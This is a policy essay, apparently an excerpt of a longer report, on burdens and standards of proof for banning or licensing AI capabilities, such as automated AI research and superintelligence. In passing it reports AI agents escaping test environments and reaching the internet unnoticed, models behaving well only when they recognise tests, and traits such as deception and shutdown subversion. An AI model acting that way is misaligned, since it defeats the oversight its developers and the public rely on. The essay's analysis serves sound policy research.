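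Casper and colleagues distinguish rules about what developers may do with AI, which are like a ban on a food ingredient, from rules about how they do it, which are like a requirement for nutrition labels. They concede that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone a ban, though not always a decisive one. But they see it as no reason to postpone duties to register large models, report incidents, admit outside assessors and protect whistleblowers, because those duties produce the missing evidence. Their paper therefore strongly supports placing a burden of production on developers, but only indirectly supports listing a capability on the basis of a hazard.

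The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Yoshua Bengio chaired and more than 100 experts helped to write, describes the problem as an "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly, but evidence about their risks arrives slowly. A government may entrench an ineffective measure if it acts early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if it waits. The report makes no policy recommendations. The dilemma does not by itself favour either side, but it undermines the idea that waiting is neutral.

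In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. They base this duty on the right to life and on precaution, which they consider a general principle of international law, though they acknowledge that its legal contours are still disputed. Even if they are right, a state might meet the duty through licensing or mandatory testing rather than a ban.

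### The call for red lines

The most prominent attempt to turn this view into international law is the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the United Nations in September 2025. Niki Iliadis of The Future Society and Charbel-Raphaël Segerie of the French Center for AI Safety led the effort. The call asks governments to agree by the end of 2026 on prohibitions with "robust enforcement mechanisms". More than 300 prominent people have signed, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, computing's highest honour.

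The organisers define red lines as prohibitions on AI uses or behaviours too dangerous to allow under any circumstances. Their examples include giving AI the authority to launch nuclear weapons and releasing AI agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure. The campaign does not endorse any particular prohibition or propose a standard of proof for adding one, and it leaves the definitions to scientists and diplomats. Leaving these questions open probably helped it attract signatures, but it postpones the hardest part of the negotiation.

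With less than a month left, governments have not reached such an agreement. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, called for international red lines in September 2026 (Stanciuc, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, 2026) and wanted independent verification (Arete News, *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’*, 2026). But on 23 November, at the close of a summit on AI safety in Barbados, Secretary-General António Guterres was still asking states to develop a framework within a year for managing AI risks (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The summit's own call to action urged investment in AI capacity in poorer countries.

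The next day, Guterres told the Security Council that countries should agree on common baselines for the most advanced systems and common methods for evaluating risks. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he also repeated his call to open negotiations on a binding treaty about lethal autonomous weapons, one of the campaign's examples. Another of its examples, a ban on AI that generates child sexual abuse material, became EU law in December 2026, but the harm was already widespread by then.

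### Sunstein's objection

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Laws of Fear* (2005), argues that the strong precautionary principle cannot guide anyone because it forbids every option, including regulation, which creates risks of its own. A ban on automated AI research might delay a medicine, slow AI safety work, or push the research into a country with fewer controls, and nobody can prove that it won't. A principle that forbids anything posing an unproven threat of harm would therefore forbid the ban as well as the research. It would also forbid doing nothing, because that leaves the original threat in place. Sunstein thinks people overlook this because some dangers come to mind more easily than others, and because they feel losses more keenly than benefits they never receive.

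The objection succeeds against the Wingspread statement, at least if read literally. It does not apply to the Rio version, which forbids nothing, and Sunstein himself does not object to weak precaution. The important question is whether any version strong enough to justify a ban can withstand the objection.

One reply is to apply the precautionary principle only to catastrophic or irreversible harms. This resolves many ordinary conflicts, because a somewhat slower search for better software could no longer block a ban. But people can usually describe a catastrophe that the ban itself might cause. The philosopher Neil Manson made this point in *Formulating the Precautionary Principle* (2002) by imagining that limits on carbon emissions might wreck the economy and eventually lead to nuclear war. Opponents of banning an AI capability can similarly suggest that a ban would give a hostile power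 a decisive military advantage, or leave the world without a cure in the next pandemic.

Defenders can also hold the dangers of a ban to the same standard of evidence as the dangers of the technology. Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014), turns this into a test of consistency, in which a version of the principle that recommends a precaution must not also rule it out. American law on fuel additives applied the idea by requiring the EPA to consider what would replace an additive before prohibiting it. This is a good reply, but officials who compare the dangers on both sides are doing much of what an ordinary cost-benefit analyst does, and precaution no longer settles the matter by itself. Their approach remains distinctive because they may act on a danger they have not proved.

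That comparison works only if both sides must meet a minimum standard of evidence, because otherwise each can keep inventing disasters. The Pfizer judgment sets one by excluding pure conjecture. Manson's nuclear war scenario would not meet it, because nobody has assessed the steps from a carbon limit to a missile launch. The claim that a ban would move AI research abroad probably would meet it, because companies do relocate in response to regulation. But this shows only that a unilateral ban might fail, not that it would make things worse.

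The view avoids paralysis by setting three conditions for a ban: the harm would be grave, evidence supports the path from the capability to the harm, and the ban's own dangers look smaller when judged by the same standard. Nudifiers easily meet these conditions. For automated AI research, people who accept the principle can still disagree about the evidence for the later steps on that path. Some think the argument that humans would lose control is sound reasoning from what AI systems already do, while others think it is the kind of conjecture that the Pfizer court ruled out.

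## The view that developers must prove safety

People may argue for years about whether humans would lose control of automated AI research. Under a reversed burden of proof, the developer loses in the meantime, because the developer has to show that a system is safe and the regulator does not have to show that it is dangerous. The Wingspread statement put the burden on the developer in a single sentence, without explaining what would satisfy it. Drug and chemical companies have worked under more detailed versions of the rule for decades.

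### Drugs and chemicals

In 1937, an American company dissolved an antibacterial drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous solvent, and sold it as a syrup. It killed more than 100 people, many of them children. No federal law required the company to test the mixture for safety, and officials could seize it only because the label called it an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence of safety before they sold a new drug.

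Under the 1938 law, a company could still start selling a drug if the FDA did not object within a fixed period, normally 60 days. An FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept the sedative thalidomide off the American market in 1960 and 1961 by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the clock. Elsewhere the drug caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children. In 1962, Congress changed the law so that a company must wait for the FDA's approval and must also prove that the drug works.

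The FDA considers a drug safe if its benefits outweigh its dangers, so it approves cancer treatments with side effects that would be unacceptable in a headache pill. Companies gather the evidence in stages, beginning with a few dozen volunteers and often ending with several thousand patients. The law forbids general sale during this time but allows supervised experiments. A rule requiring AI developers to prove safety would need a similar exception. The comparison is imperfect for automated AI research, because the feared accident could happen during the experiment.

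The EU's chemicals regulation, REACH, has an article entitled "No data, no market". Companies that make or import at least a tonne of a substance a year must register it and supply information about its properties, and they must supply more tests as the tonnage rises. This is mostly a burden of production, because the European Chemicals Agency checks that each file is complete but does not certify that the substance is safe. The agency had to examine closely only 5% of the files in each tonnage band until 2020, when the European Commission raised the figure to 20%.

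The EU can put a "substance of very high concern", such as one that causes cancer, on a list of substances that nobody may use after a set date without permission. Officials must first identify the dangerous property, so a company does not have to answer an unsubstantiated suspicion. The burden of proof then moves to the company applying for permission, which must show either that it controls the risk adequately or that the benefits outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists. This list is probably the closest existing model for a reversed burden on AI capabilities, although it is not strictly a prohibited list because a company can earn an exemption.

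### Why the developer should carry the burden

The classic statement of the argument comes from a case about nuclear tests. In 1995, France announced that it would resume underground tests in the South Pacific, and New Zealand asked the International Court of Justice to reopen an older case about French tests in the atmosphere. The court refused by twelve votes to three because the older case had not concerned underground tests. Judge Christopher Weeramantry wrote in dissent that a country that fears irreversible environmental damage may struggle to prove its case because the other side holds most of the necessary information. France controlled the atolls and had the best data on the rock beneath them. In his view, the precautionary principle had developed to address this problem. He thought New Zealand had made a prima facie case, meaning one strong enough to call for an answer, and that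 France had to provide that answer.

A dissent has no legal force, but its reasoning applies readily to AI because the developer has the training records, the internal test results and the logs of what went wrong.

However, the developer may not know much either. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, says that more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI found a way onto the internet and exchanged tens of thousands of messages, and that the company took nearly two weeks to notice. An outsider would have had little chance of discovering this sooner, which supports Weeramantry's point, but OpenAI itself did not have the information during those two weeks. Druzin and colleagues quote a 2023 open letter warning that even the creators of powerful AI systems cannot understand or reliably control them.

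The better argument is therefore about incentives. If the regulator must prove danger, a developer benefits from never looking for problems, because the evidence that could support a ban will not exist. Requiring the developer to prove safety gives it a reason to pay for research, because it cannot release its product without evidence. Fairness also supports this requirement, since the developer takes the profit and can recover the cost of testing from its customers. The fairness argument is weaker, because patients and other users also benefit from AI and would bear some of the harm from delay.

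The legal scholars Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale apply the rule to ordinary high-risk AI in *Licensing High-Risk Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They would treat such systems as unlawful until the developer justifies them to a licensing body. The developer would have to show that its system is accurate and secure, does not discriminate or manipulate, and has a legitimate purpose. The EU AI Act is less strict, since most providers of high-risk systems assess their own products without needing official approval.

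Malgieri and Pasquale's proposal would help most with harm that is hard to trace, such as a hiring tool's bias against older applicants. The seller can compare the tool's scores on thousands of applications that differ only in the applicant's age. Requiring that test before sale is a modest demand, and there seems to be little reason to make a rejected applicant supply the evidence instead.

### The Hormones ruling

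A reversed burden becomes unreasonable if regulators treat any remaining doubt as proof of danger. The Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization (WTO), which heard appeals in trade disputes, addressed this problem in its 1998 Hormones ruling. The United States and Canada had challenged an EU ban on beef from cattle treated with any of six growth hormones. WTO food safety rules require governments to base such measures on a risk assessment, and the EU relied largely on studies of the hormones' general potential to cause cancer. Those studies did not examine residues in meat from treated cattle, the specific danger the EU claimed to be preventing.

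The Appellate Body ruled against the ban for this reason. It also observed that science can never give absolute certainty that a substance will not harm anyone, and held that this theoretical uncertainty is not the risk governments are supposed to assess. But it allowed governments to rely on a minority view from qualified and respected scientists who have studied the danger in question. The complaining countries had to make a prima facie case against the ban before the EU had to defend it.

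Most AI laws would fall under other trade rules, so the ruling would not bind them directly. But its logic still places a sensible limit on the view that developers must prove safety. A regulator should have to identify a specific way a capability could cause harm before asking the developer to show that the danger is acceptably small. Weeramantry's dissent and the EU's list of dangerous chemicals both follow this order.

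### Safety cases

A developer that has to prove safety could use what engineers call a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. British law made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil installations after an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The operator starts with a main claim, such as "workers can escape a fire", divides it into smaller claims, and supports each one with evidence.

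A safety case for an image generator might claim that the product creates a sexual image of a real person without their consent in fewer than one in a million requests. It might support this with smaller claims that its filters recognise such requests, that rewording them does not defeat the filters, and that customers cannot easily remove the protection. Testers could check all of these claims. A nudifier's operator could not write a credible safety case, because the product exists to create the images that the case would have to rule out.

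For AI that might cause a catastrophe, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, describe four kinds of argument:

- Inability: the system could not cause the catastrophe even if it tried.
- Control: it might try, but the developer's safeguards would stop it.
- Trustworthiness: it could cause the catastrophe, but it would not try.
- Deference: AI advisers that people have good reason to trust judge the system to be safe.

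Inability is the simplest argument, but developers can no longer use it once their systems are capable enough. A system that automates AI research is useful because it can do the work that makes AI more powerful, so its developer would probably have to argue from control or trustworthiness. Control is easier to test, since a company can instruct a model to attack its safeguards and see whether they hold. Trustworthiness requires evidence about what a system would do when nobody is checking, and a capable system may behave well in a test because it recognises the test. Automated research also raises a problem that oil platforms do not. If each system designs its successor, a safety case for the first is little evidence that the third is safe, so the developer would need a new case for each generation or one that covers the whole process.

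A safety case can also become a paperwork exercise that misses real dangers. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft with a recent safety case caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and had missed the danger that probably destroyed it. A company that wants to sell a product has a stronger motive to make the same mistake. The method therefore depends on a regulator with enough expertise, access and independence to reject a bad case.

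### The Statement on Superintelligence

Two recent proposals would apply something like a reversed burden of proof to the most advanced AI. The shorter one, the Statement on Superintelligence, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which its preamble describes as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on technological risks, published the statement in October 2025. More than 100,000 people have signed it, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the political strategist Steve Bannon.

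The prohibition would last until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build superintelligence safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The first condition is a very high standard of proof. The FDA can approve a drug while some scientists object, but under the statement a substantial minority of sceptical researchers could keep the ban in place indefinitely. Since informed people differ so widely about AI risk, this could happen even if the technology were safe. Supporters can reply that a mistake would affect everyone and that nobody could withdraw the product afterwards.

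The second condition concerns public consent more than proof. Under it, a superintelligence that every expert considered safe would remain illegal if the public did not want it. Requiring consent is defensible, but no test result could satisfy that requirement. The statement also does not name anyone to decide whether the conditions hold, so a law would have to do so.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

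The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493) is much more detailed. Senator Sanders of Vermont and Representative Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced it on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. It has not become law, and Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reported that it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

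The bill contains a permanent ban, a ban on warning signs and a temporary pause. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the permanent ban covers any system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The earlier summary from Sanders and Casar also covered systems that match human performance, or that someone could easily modify to do so.

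The ban on warning signs is more unusual. Del Schlangen, writing in the libertarian magazine Reason in November 2026, explains that the bill defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six, and nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one of them. Schlangen's article and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describe these five:

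- automating or greatly accelerating AI research and development
- circumventing restrictions to hack into computers
- giving "uplift" to the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceiving humans
- modifying its own functions

In their 3 September announcement, the sponsors also gave subverting shutdown commands as an example of the dangerous abilities they wanted to ban.

The pause would apply to systems trained with 10^25 or more computing operations. The EU AI Act uses the same figure to presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks. According to Stan, the pause would start immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. It has no end date, so Congress could prolong it without any new evidence of danger if it failed to fund the department or if the Senate refused to confirm the department's leaders.

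Afterwards, any company that builds or sells advanced AI would need a charter from the department. It would have to submit a plan before development and get final approval before releasing a system to the public. People who break the law could face up to 20 years in prison, a penalty Sanders and Casar compare to the existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face what their summary calls a "corporate death penalty", a term that usually means forced dissolution. The department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence.

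Only the approval process fully reverses the burden of proof, because a developer can meet that burden by supplying good enough evidence. The permanent ban is stricter, since no evidence of safety would lift it. The ban on precursors also does not depend on safety, so a company with excellent safeguards would still break it by possessing a system with a listed trait. In a criminal trial, though, the prosecution would have to prove that the system had the trait.

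The sponsors argue that they are only holding companies to their own promises. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders points out that Meta and OpenAI said in 2025 that they would halt development if they could not keep a system safe, and that Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023. But each company decides for itself whether it has met the condition. Some employees want a stricter arrangement. Fortune quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who endorsed the bill because superintelligence "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong".

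### Proving a negative

Regulators that place the burden of proof on developers usually set a tolerance and ask the developer to show that the risk falls below it. A common complaint is that this burden requires developers to prove a negative, but regulators rarely ask for proof that a system will never cause a disaster, which no amount of testing can provide.

If failures are independent and the tests resemble real use, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n, where p is the chance of failure in one trial. This drops to about 5% when n is 3/p. A developer that runs 3,000 trials without a failure can therefore be about 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 1,000, but it would need about three million to show a rate below one in a million. An image generator can produce three million test pictures at a reasonable cost. Drug companies cannot test on three million people,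 which is one reason rare side effects often appear only after a drug goes on sale.

Aviation deals with much smaller probabilities. Regulators in the United States and Europe expect a failure that would destroy an airliner to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, too long to check with test flights, so engineers calculate the probability from the failure rates of the airliner's parts. If two independent controls each fail once in 100,000 hours, both should fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours.

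The calculation is unreliable if its assumptions are wrong. Software on the Boeing 737 MAX could push the aircraft's nose down in response to a single faulty sensor, and Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Aviation regulators also do not ask for a failure probability for software itself, because design errors, unlike wear in parts, have no known rate. They instead require a disciplined development process, with more demanding checks for more critical functions.

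This weakens aviation as a model for advanced AI. The failures that worry people most are closer to design errors than to worn parts, and safeguards may not be independent of each other. If a developer uses one copy of a model to monitor another, both may share the same flaw, and multiplying their failure rates would then understate the risk. The reply to the objection works well for frequent, limited harms such as sexual images. For loss of control, a developer could show that particular safeguards withstood particular attacks, but could not yet derive a trustworthy figure such as one in a million. A regulator that insisted on such a figure would in effect be banning the capability permanently, and it would be more honest to say so.

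### Traits that existing systems already have

Schlangen objects mainly to the list of precursors. The sponsors said in the press release introducing the bill that current models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI", and both abilities are on the list. He concludes in Reason that, by the sponsors' own account, the bill would outlaw systems that leading companies already develop.

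He also notes that the first trait covers systems that automate AI research or "greatly accelerate" it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. It is debatable whether a doubling is "great", but the word "automate" has no such qualification. The bill mentions recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, only once and does not define it.

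Supporters of the bill could accept the conclusion and say that existing systems should stop. Casar has called for an immediate ban on AI that is too powerful to control. But according to Roll Call, he also spoke of the medical breakthroughs AI might bring and told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems. Loosely written traits make that promise hard to keep. A ban on deceiving humans, read broadly, would cover a poker program that bluffs. Vague wording is more serious because the bill carries criminal penalties, which Schlangen reports apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. A researcher who continued training a model while knowing that it might develop a listed trait could face prison.

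Better drafting would answer much of this. Legislators could define each trait by a published test and a level of performance, or let developers keep a system with a trait if they prove they control it. Casar now favours a "skinny bill" that would ban only recursive self-improvement until people have better control over it, and he thinks some Republicans might support the bill. A narrower bill would still have to distinguish AI that assists with research from AI that automates it, and existing systems already do a good deal of both.

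### Permanence and who gains

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, nonetheless opposes the bill's permanent, unilateral ban on research into superhuman AI. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Marcus, 2026), he accepts that a pause of several years may be necessary and says that the United States certainly needs an AI agency. But he thinks the ban is too broad and would leave the country behind, and that the sponsors underestimate how hard it is to measure whether a machine exceeds human ability. He was responding to the September announcement, before the full text appeared.

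Marcus prefers wording by Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who helped found the Future of Life Institute. It would let narrow tools and systems well below the frontier continue, but developers could build more general and autonomous systems only if they could "demonstrate with high assurance to a capable independent authority" that they had sufficient control and oversight. Marcus likes this because it gives companies a goal to meet, whereas only an act of Congress could undo the permanent ban. This is a good argument for making a ban conditional, since a company has more reason to spend money on safety if success would earn it permission to proceed.

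His complaint about leaving the United States behind also applies to the rule he prefers, since American developers would face a test that foreign rivals would not. The bill's sponsors at least propose to seek international agreements, and would require the new department to work with the State Department on them. Roll Call reports that Casar has heard objections, some from the technology industry, to a mandatory American pause without such an agreement. President Trump, who has described AI as a race the United States is winning, is unlikely to negotiate one on these terms.

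Evidence from the drug industry gives some support to Narayanan and Kapoor's worry that licences would concentrate the market. Wouters, McKee and Luyten (2020), in *Estimated Research and Development Investment Needed to Bring a New Medicine to Market*, put the median cost of developing a new drug at about $1 billion, including failures. Only part of that goes to satisfying regulators, but a small company often has to sell a promising drug to a bigger one that can afford the final trials. An AI start-up that needed a charter and an elaborate safety case could also have to sell to a bigger company.

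Regulators can reduce the problem. REACH makes companies that register the same chemical share data so that they do not repeat the same animal tests, and an AI law could let small developers rely on a safety case for the model they build on. A high computing threshold also exempts most small developers, though it would stop working if developers learned to build equally dangerous systems with less computing power. The largest companies would lose the most during a pause because they train the most advanced systems. They would probably gain once it ended, because they could afford the lawyers, testers and engineers needed for approval and new competitors could not.

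## The view that the proof required should fall as the possible loss grows

A regulator drawing up a prohibited list can err by banning a harmless capability or by permitting a harmful one. Supporters of this view think the standard of proof should depend on how much worse one error would be than the other. Most people already think this way about smoke alarms. They put up with burnt toast setting off the alarm every few weeks because missing one real fire would be far worse.

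### The proof threshold

Suppose a regulator must either permit a capability or ban it for good. Let p be the probability that the capability is harmful, L the loss if it is harmful and the regulator permits it, and B the benefit people lose if it is harmless and the regulator bans it. On average, permission costs pL and a ban costs (1 − p)B, so the ban is cheaper when

pL > (1 − p)B

Adding pB to both sides and dividing by B + L gives

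p > B / (B + L)

The right-hand side is the proof threshold, the probability of harm above which a ban has a lower expected loss than permission. If B is 10 and L is 5, the threshold is 10/15, or about 67%, and the regulator needs fairly strong evidence. If B is 10 but L is 1,000, the threshold is 10/1,010, or about 1%. The units don't matter as long as B and L share them.

Familiar legal standards fit the formula reasonably well. When the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, which is how lawyers usually describe "more likely than not", though Cheng (2013), in *Reconceptualizing the Burden of Proof*, would replace the fixed cut-off with a ratio of probabilities. A threshold of 90% for a criminal conviction makes sense if convicting an innocent person is nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one. Nudifiers are an easy case, because almost nobody would lose anything of value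 from a ban and the probability of harm is close to 100%.

The formula leaves out regulated permission, which is often the realistic alternative to a ban. Suppose p is 2%, B is 10 and L is 1,000. The expected loss is 20 with permission and 9.8 with a ban, so a ban is better under the formula. But if safeguards would remove four-fifths of the risk and add a loss of 2, the expected loss with regulated permission would be only 6. A regulator should therefore estimate p assuming the capability is subject to ordinary rules.

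The American legal scholar Louis Kaplow has a different theory of how strong evidence should be. In *Burden of Proof*, Kaplow (2011) asks what standard a court should use to hold people liable if the aim is to maximise social welfare. A lower standard deters more harmful acts, but it also discourages good ones, because some people will give up a useful activity for fear of being wrongly punished. The best standard depends on the size of these two effects. It has little to do with how likely a particular defendant is to be guilty. The proof threshold is a rule based on "Bayesian posteriors", meaning probabilities updated in the light of the evidence, and in *Optimal Proof Burdens, Deterrence, and the Chilling of Desirable Behavior*, Kaplow (2011) stresses how far his approach departs from rules of that kind.

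Kaplow's main analysis therefore suits fines for breaking a ban better than the decision to impose one. A regulator deciding whether to list a capability is setting rules for future conduct, not judging past conduct as a court does, so it can reasonably compare the likely consequences directly. His point about discouraging good conduct still applies, because if regulators list capabilities on a 1% suspicion, companies will avoid useful research that looks similar. B should include that lost research.

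### Why a temporary ban can beat a permanent one

A provisional listing is a temporary ban that lapses unless evidence gathered in the meantime supports making it permanent. It can be the best choice even when the probability of harm is too low to justify a permanent ban.

Suppose p is 0.5%, B is 10 and L is 1,000. The threshold is about 1%, so if the only alternative is a permanent ban, the regulator should permit the capability. Suppose instead that the regulator can ban it for a year while researchers test it. The test correctly flags 90% of harmful capabilities (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 90% of harmless ones (its specificity). The regulator makes the ban permanent if the capability fails and lifts it otherwise. If the capability is harmless, a year's delay removes 1 of the 10 units of benefit.

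| Choice | Average loss if harmful | Average loss if harmless | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permit now | 1,000 | 0 | 5 |
| Ban for good | 0 | 10 | 9.95 |
| Ban for a year and test | 100 | 1.9 | about 2.4 |

The 100 in the last row reflects the test missing one harmful capability in ten. The 1.9 combines a 90% chance of losing one year's benefit with a 10% chance of losing all of it. The expected loss from provisional listing is less than half that from permission because the test can move the probability of harm across the threshold. A failed test raises it from 0.5% to about 4.3%, and a passed test lowers it to about 0.06%.

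About 96% of the capabilities that failed the test would be harmless, because harmless ones are much more common to begin with. Permanently banning a capability that failed would still carry a lower expected loss than permitting it, but a second, independent test would probably be better than either.

The result assumes that the test itself does no harm, which is doubtful for automated AI research. It also assumes that developers obey the ban and that the system they release a year later resembles the one researchers tested. With the other numbers unchanged, a provisional listing is better than immediate permission only if the test catches more than about 38% of harmful capabilities. The test could catch fewer than that if a system recognises tests and behaves well in them.

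The regulator must also be willing to lift the ban. On the evidence for AI regulation, Lawfare quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as wanting a search that "could also turn up evidence of a lack of danger". If no result would persuade officials to lift the ban, the year of testing serves no purpose and the ban is effectively permanent.

### Irreversible and catastrophic harm

Sunstein rejects the strong precautionary principle but has defended narrower rules for extreme risks. In *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007), he argues that it is often worth giving something up to avoid an irreversible loss while people learn more. He compares this to buying a financial option, in which an investor pays a small sum now for the right to decide later. In the example above, whatever is lost through the one-year delay corresponds to the sum the investor pays. Anthropic appealed to a similar idea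 in June 2026, writing that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause" AI development, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

Sunstein also wants regulators to count the full expected loss from a catastrophe, because people tend to ignore disasters that are unlikely and hard to picture. He would sometimes have regulators spend more than the expected loss to gain a margin of safety, as homeowners do when they buy fire insurance for more than its average payout. However, he points out that precautions can also do irreversible harm. Society can usually recover from a year's delay in a new technology, but a patient may die waiting for a treatment.

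### If-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, turned similar reasoning into a practical scheme in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A developer or government decides in advance which protections must be in place if an AI system gains a certain dangerous capability, and commits to delaying the system if they aren't ready. For example, if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer must make sure that users can't easily get that help from it.

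The commitment is attractive because people who disagree about p can still agree to it. Someone who thinks the capability is decades away expects to give up nothing, while someone who thinks it is imminent gets protection in time. The commitment also fixes the standard of proof before anyone knows whose product will be affected, so it is harder for a company to argue later for a standard that suits it. The commitment works only if the trigger comes early enough and testers notice when a system reaches it.

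Rishi Bommasani and colleagues supported part of this approach in *Science* in 2025. They argue that AI policy should rest on evidence and help produce it, for instance through pre-release testing, company disclosure and protection for independent researchers. Bommasani had earlier led the seventeen researchers who asked for strong evidence before "highly committal" policies. That request fits the proof threshold, which rises with the harm a mistaken ban would do. It would count much more against a permanent ban on automated AI research than against a short one.

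### When a company cannot rule out danger

Anthropic applied a low standard of proof to its own product when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its policy required extra safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with a basic technical education make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 could do this, but it added the safeguards because it could no longer clearly rule the danger out, as it had for every earlier model. The safeguards included filters to block help with such weapons and stronger security against theft of the model. OpenAI made a similar decision two months later, when it treated its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology without definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe harm.

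"Cannot rule out" is a sensible trigger for safeguards because they cost much less than a ban. If effective safeguards cost 0.1, a ban costs 10, and the possible loss L is 1,000, the probability of harm needed to justify acting falls from about 1% for a ban to about 0.01% for safeguards. The same trigger would be much too sensitive for a permanent listing, because testers can rarely rule out a danger and a broad enough definition of danger would cover almost any advanced model.

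In February 2026, Anthropic loosened its policy by dropping its promise to stop training whenever its safeguards fell short. It argued that a pause by one company would do little good if its rivals continued. It now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and publishes regular reports on risk. Voluntary commitments can therefore weaken just when they become hard to keep, which is a reason to put the most important ones into law.

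Amodei has since called for such laws. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists Amodei's five proposed principles for legislation, which include testing and auditing, outside evaluators embedded in companies, and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Amodei also proposes that a company wait for a time after finishing a new model before it develops stronger AI with internal models that could advance the frontier. This would work much like a short provisional listing of automated AI research, renewed with each model. Anthropic has already delayed some training, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

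### OpenAI's proposed limits

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents human control as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit it. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before passing each of a series of capability thresholds, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. The developer would therefore have to supply more evidence as its system became more powerful and, presumably, capable of more damage.

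The proposal followed one from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. In September, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quoted his view that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". In November, he suggested that developers agree not to cross common limits until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

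The limits would depend partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. If a model always gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. (Models predict fragments of words rather than whole words.) Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, which they call pretraining loss because it reflects the first stage of training, when a model learns from large amounts of text.

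Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that OpenAI's post does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The educational technologist Stephen Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". His criticism of the proposed rule is fair, though OpenAI did give something up for caution when it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped its test environment.

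Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but described three drawbacks of using loss as a limit.

Loss doesn't capture what models learn in reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which they practise tasks and receive rewards. According to Kaplan's figures in 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a composite measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

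Kaplan also thinks companies could easily make their loss look worse without making the model weaker. A limit on pretraining alone would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic also points out that companies could use the time to find better ways to train models. Kaplan would also track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

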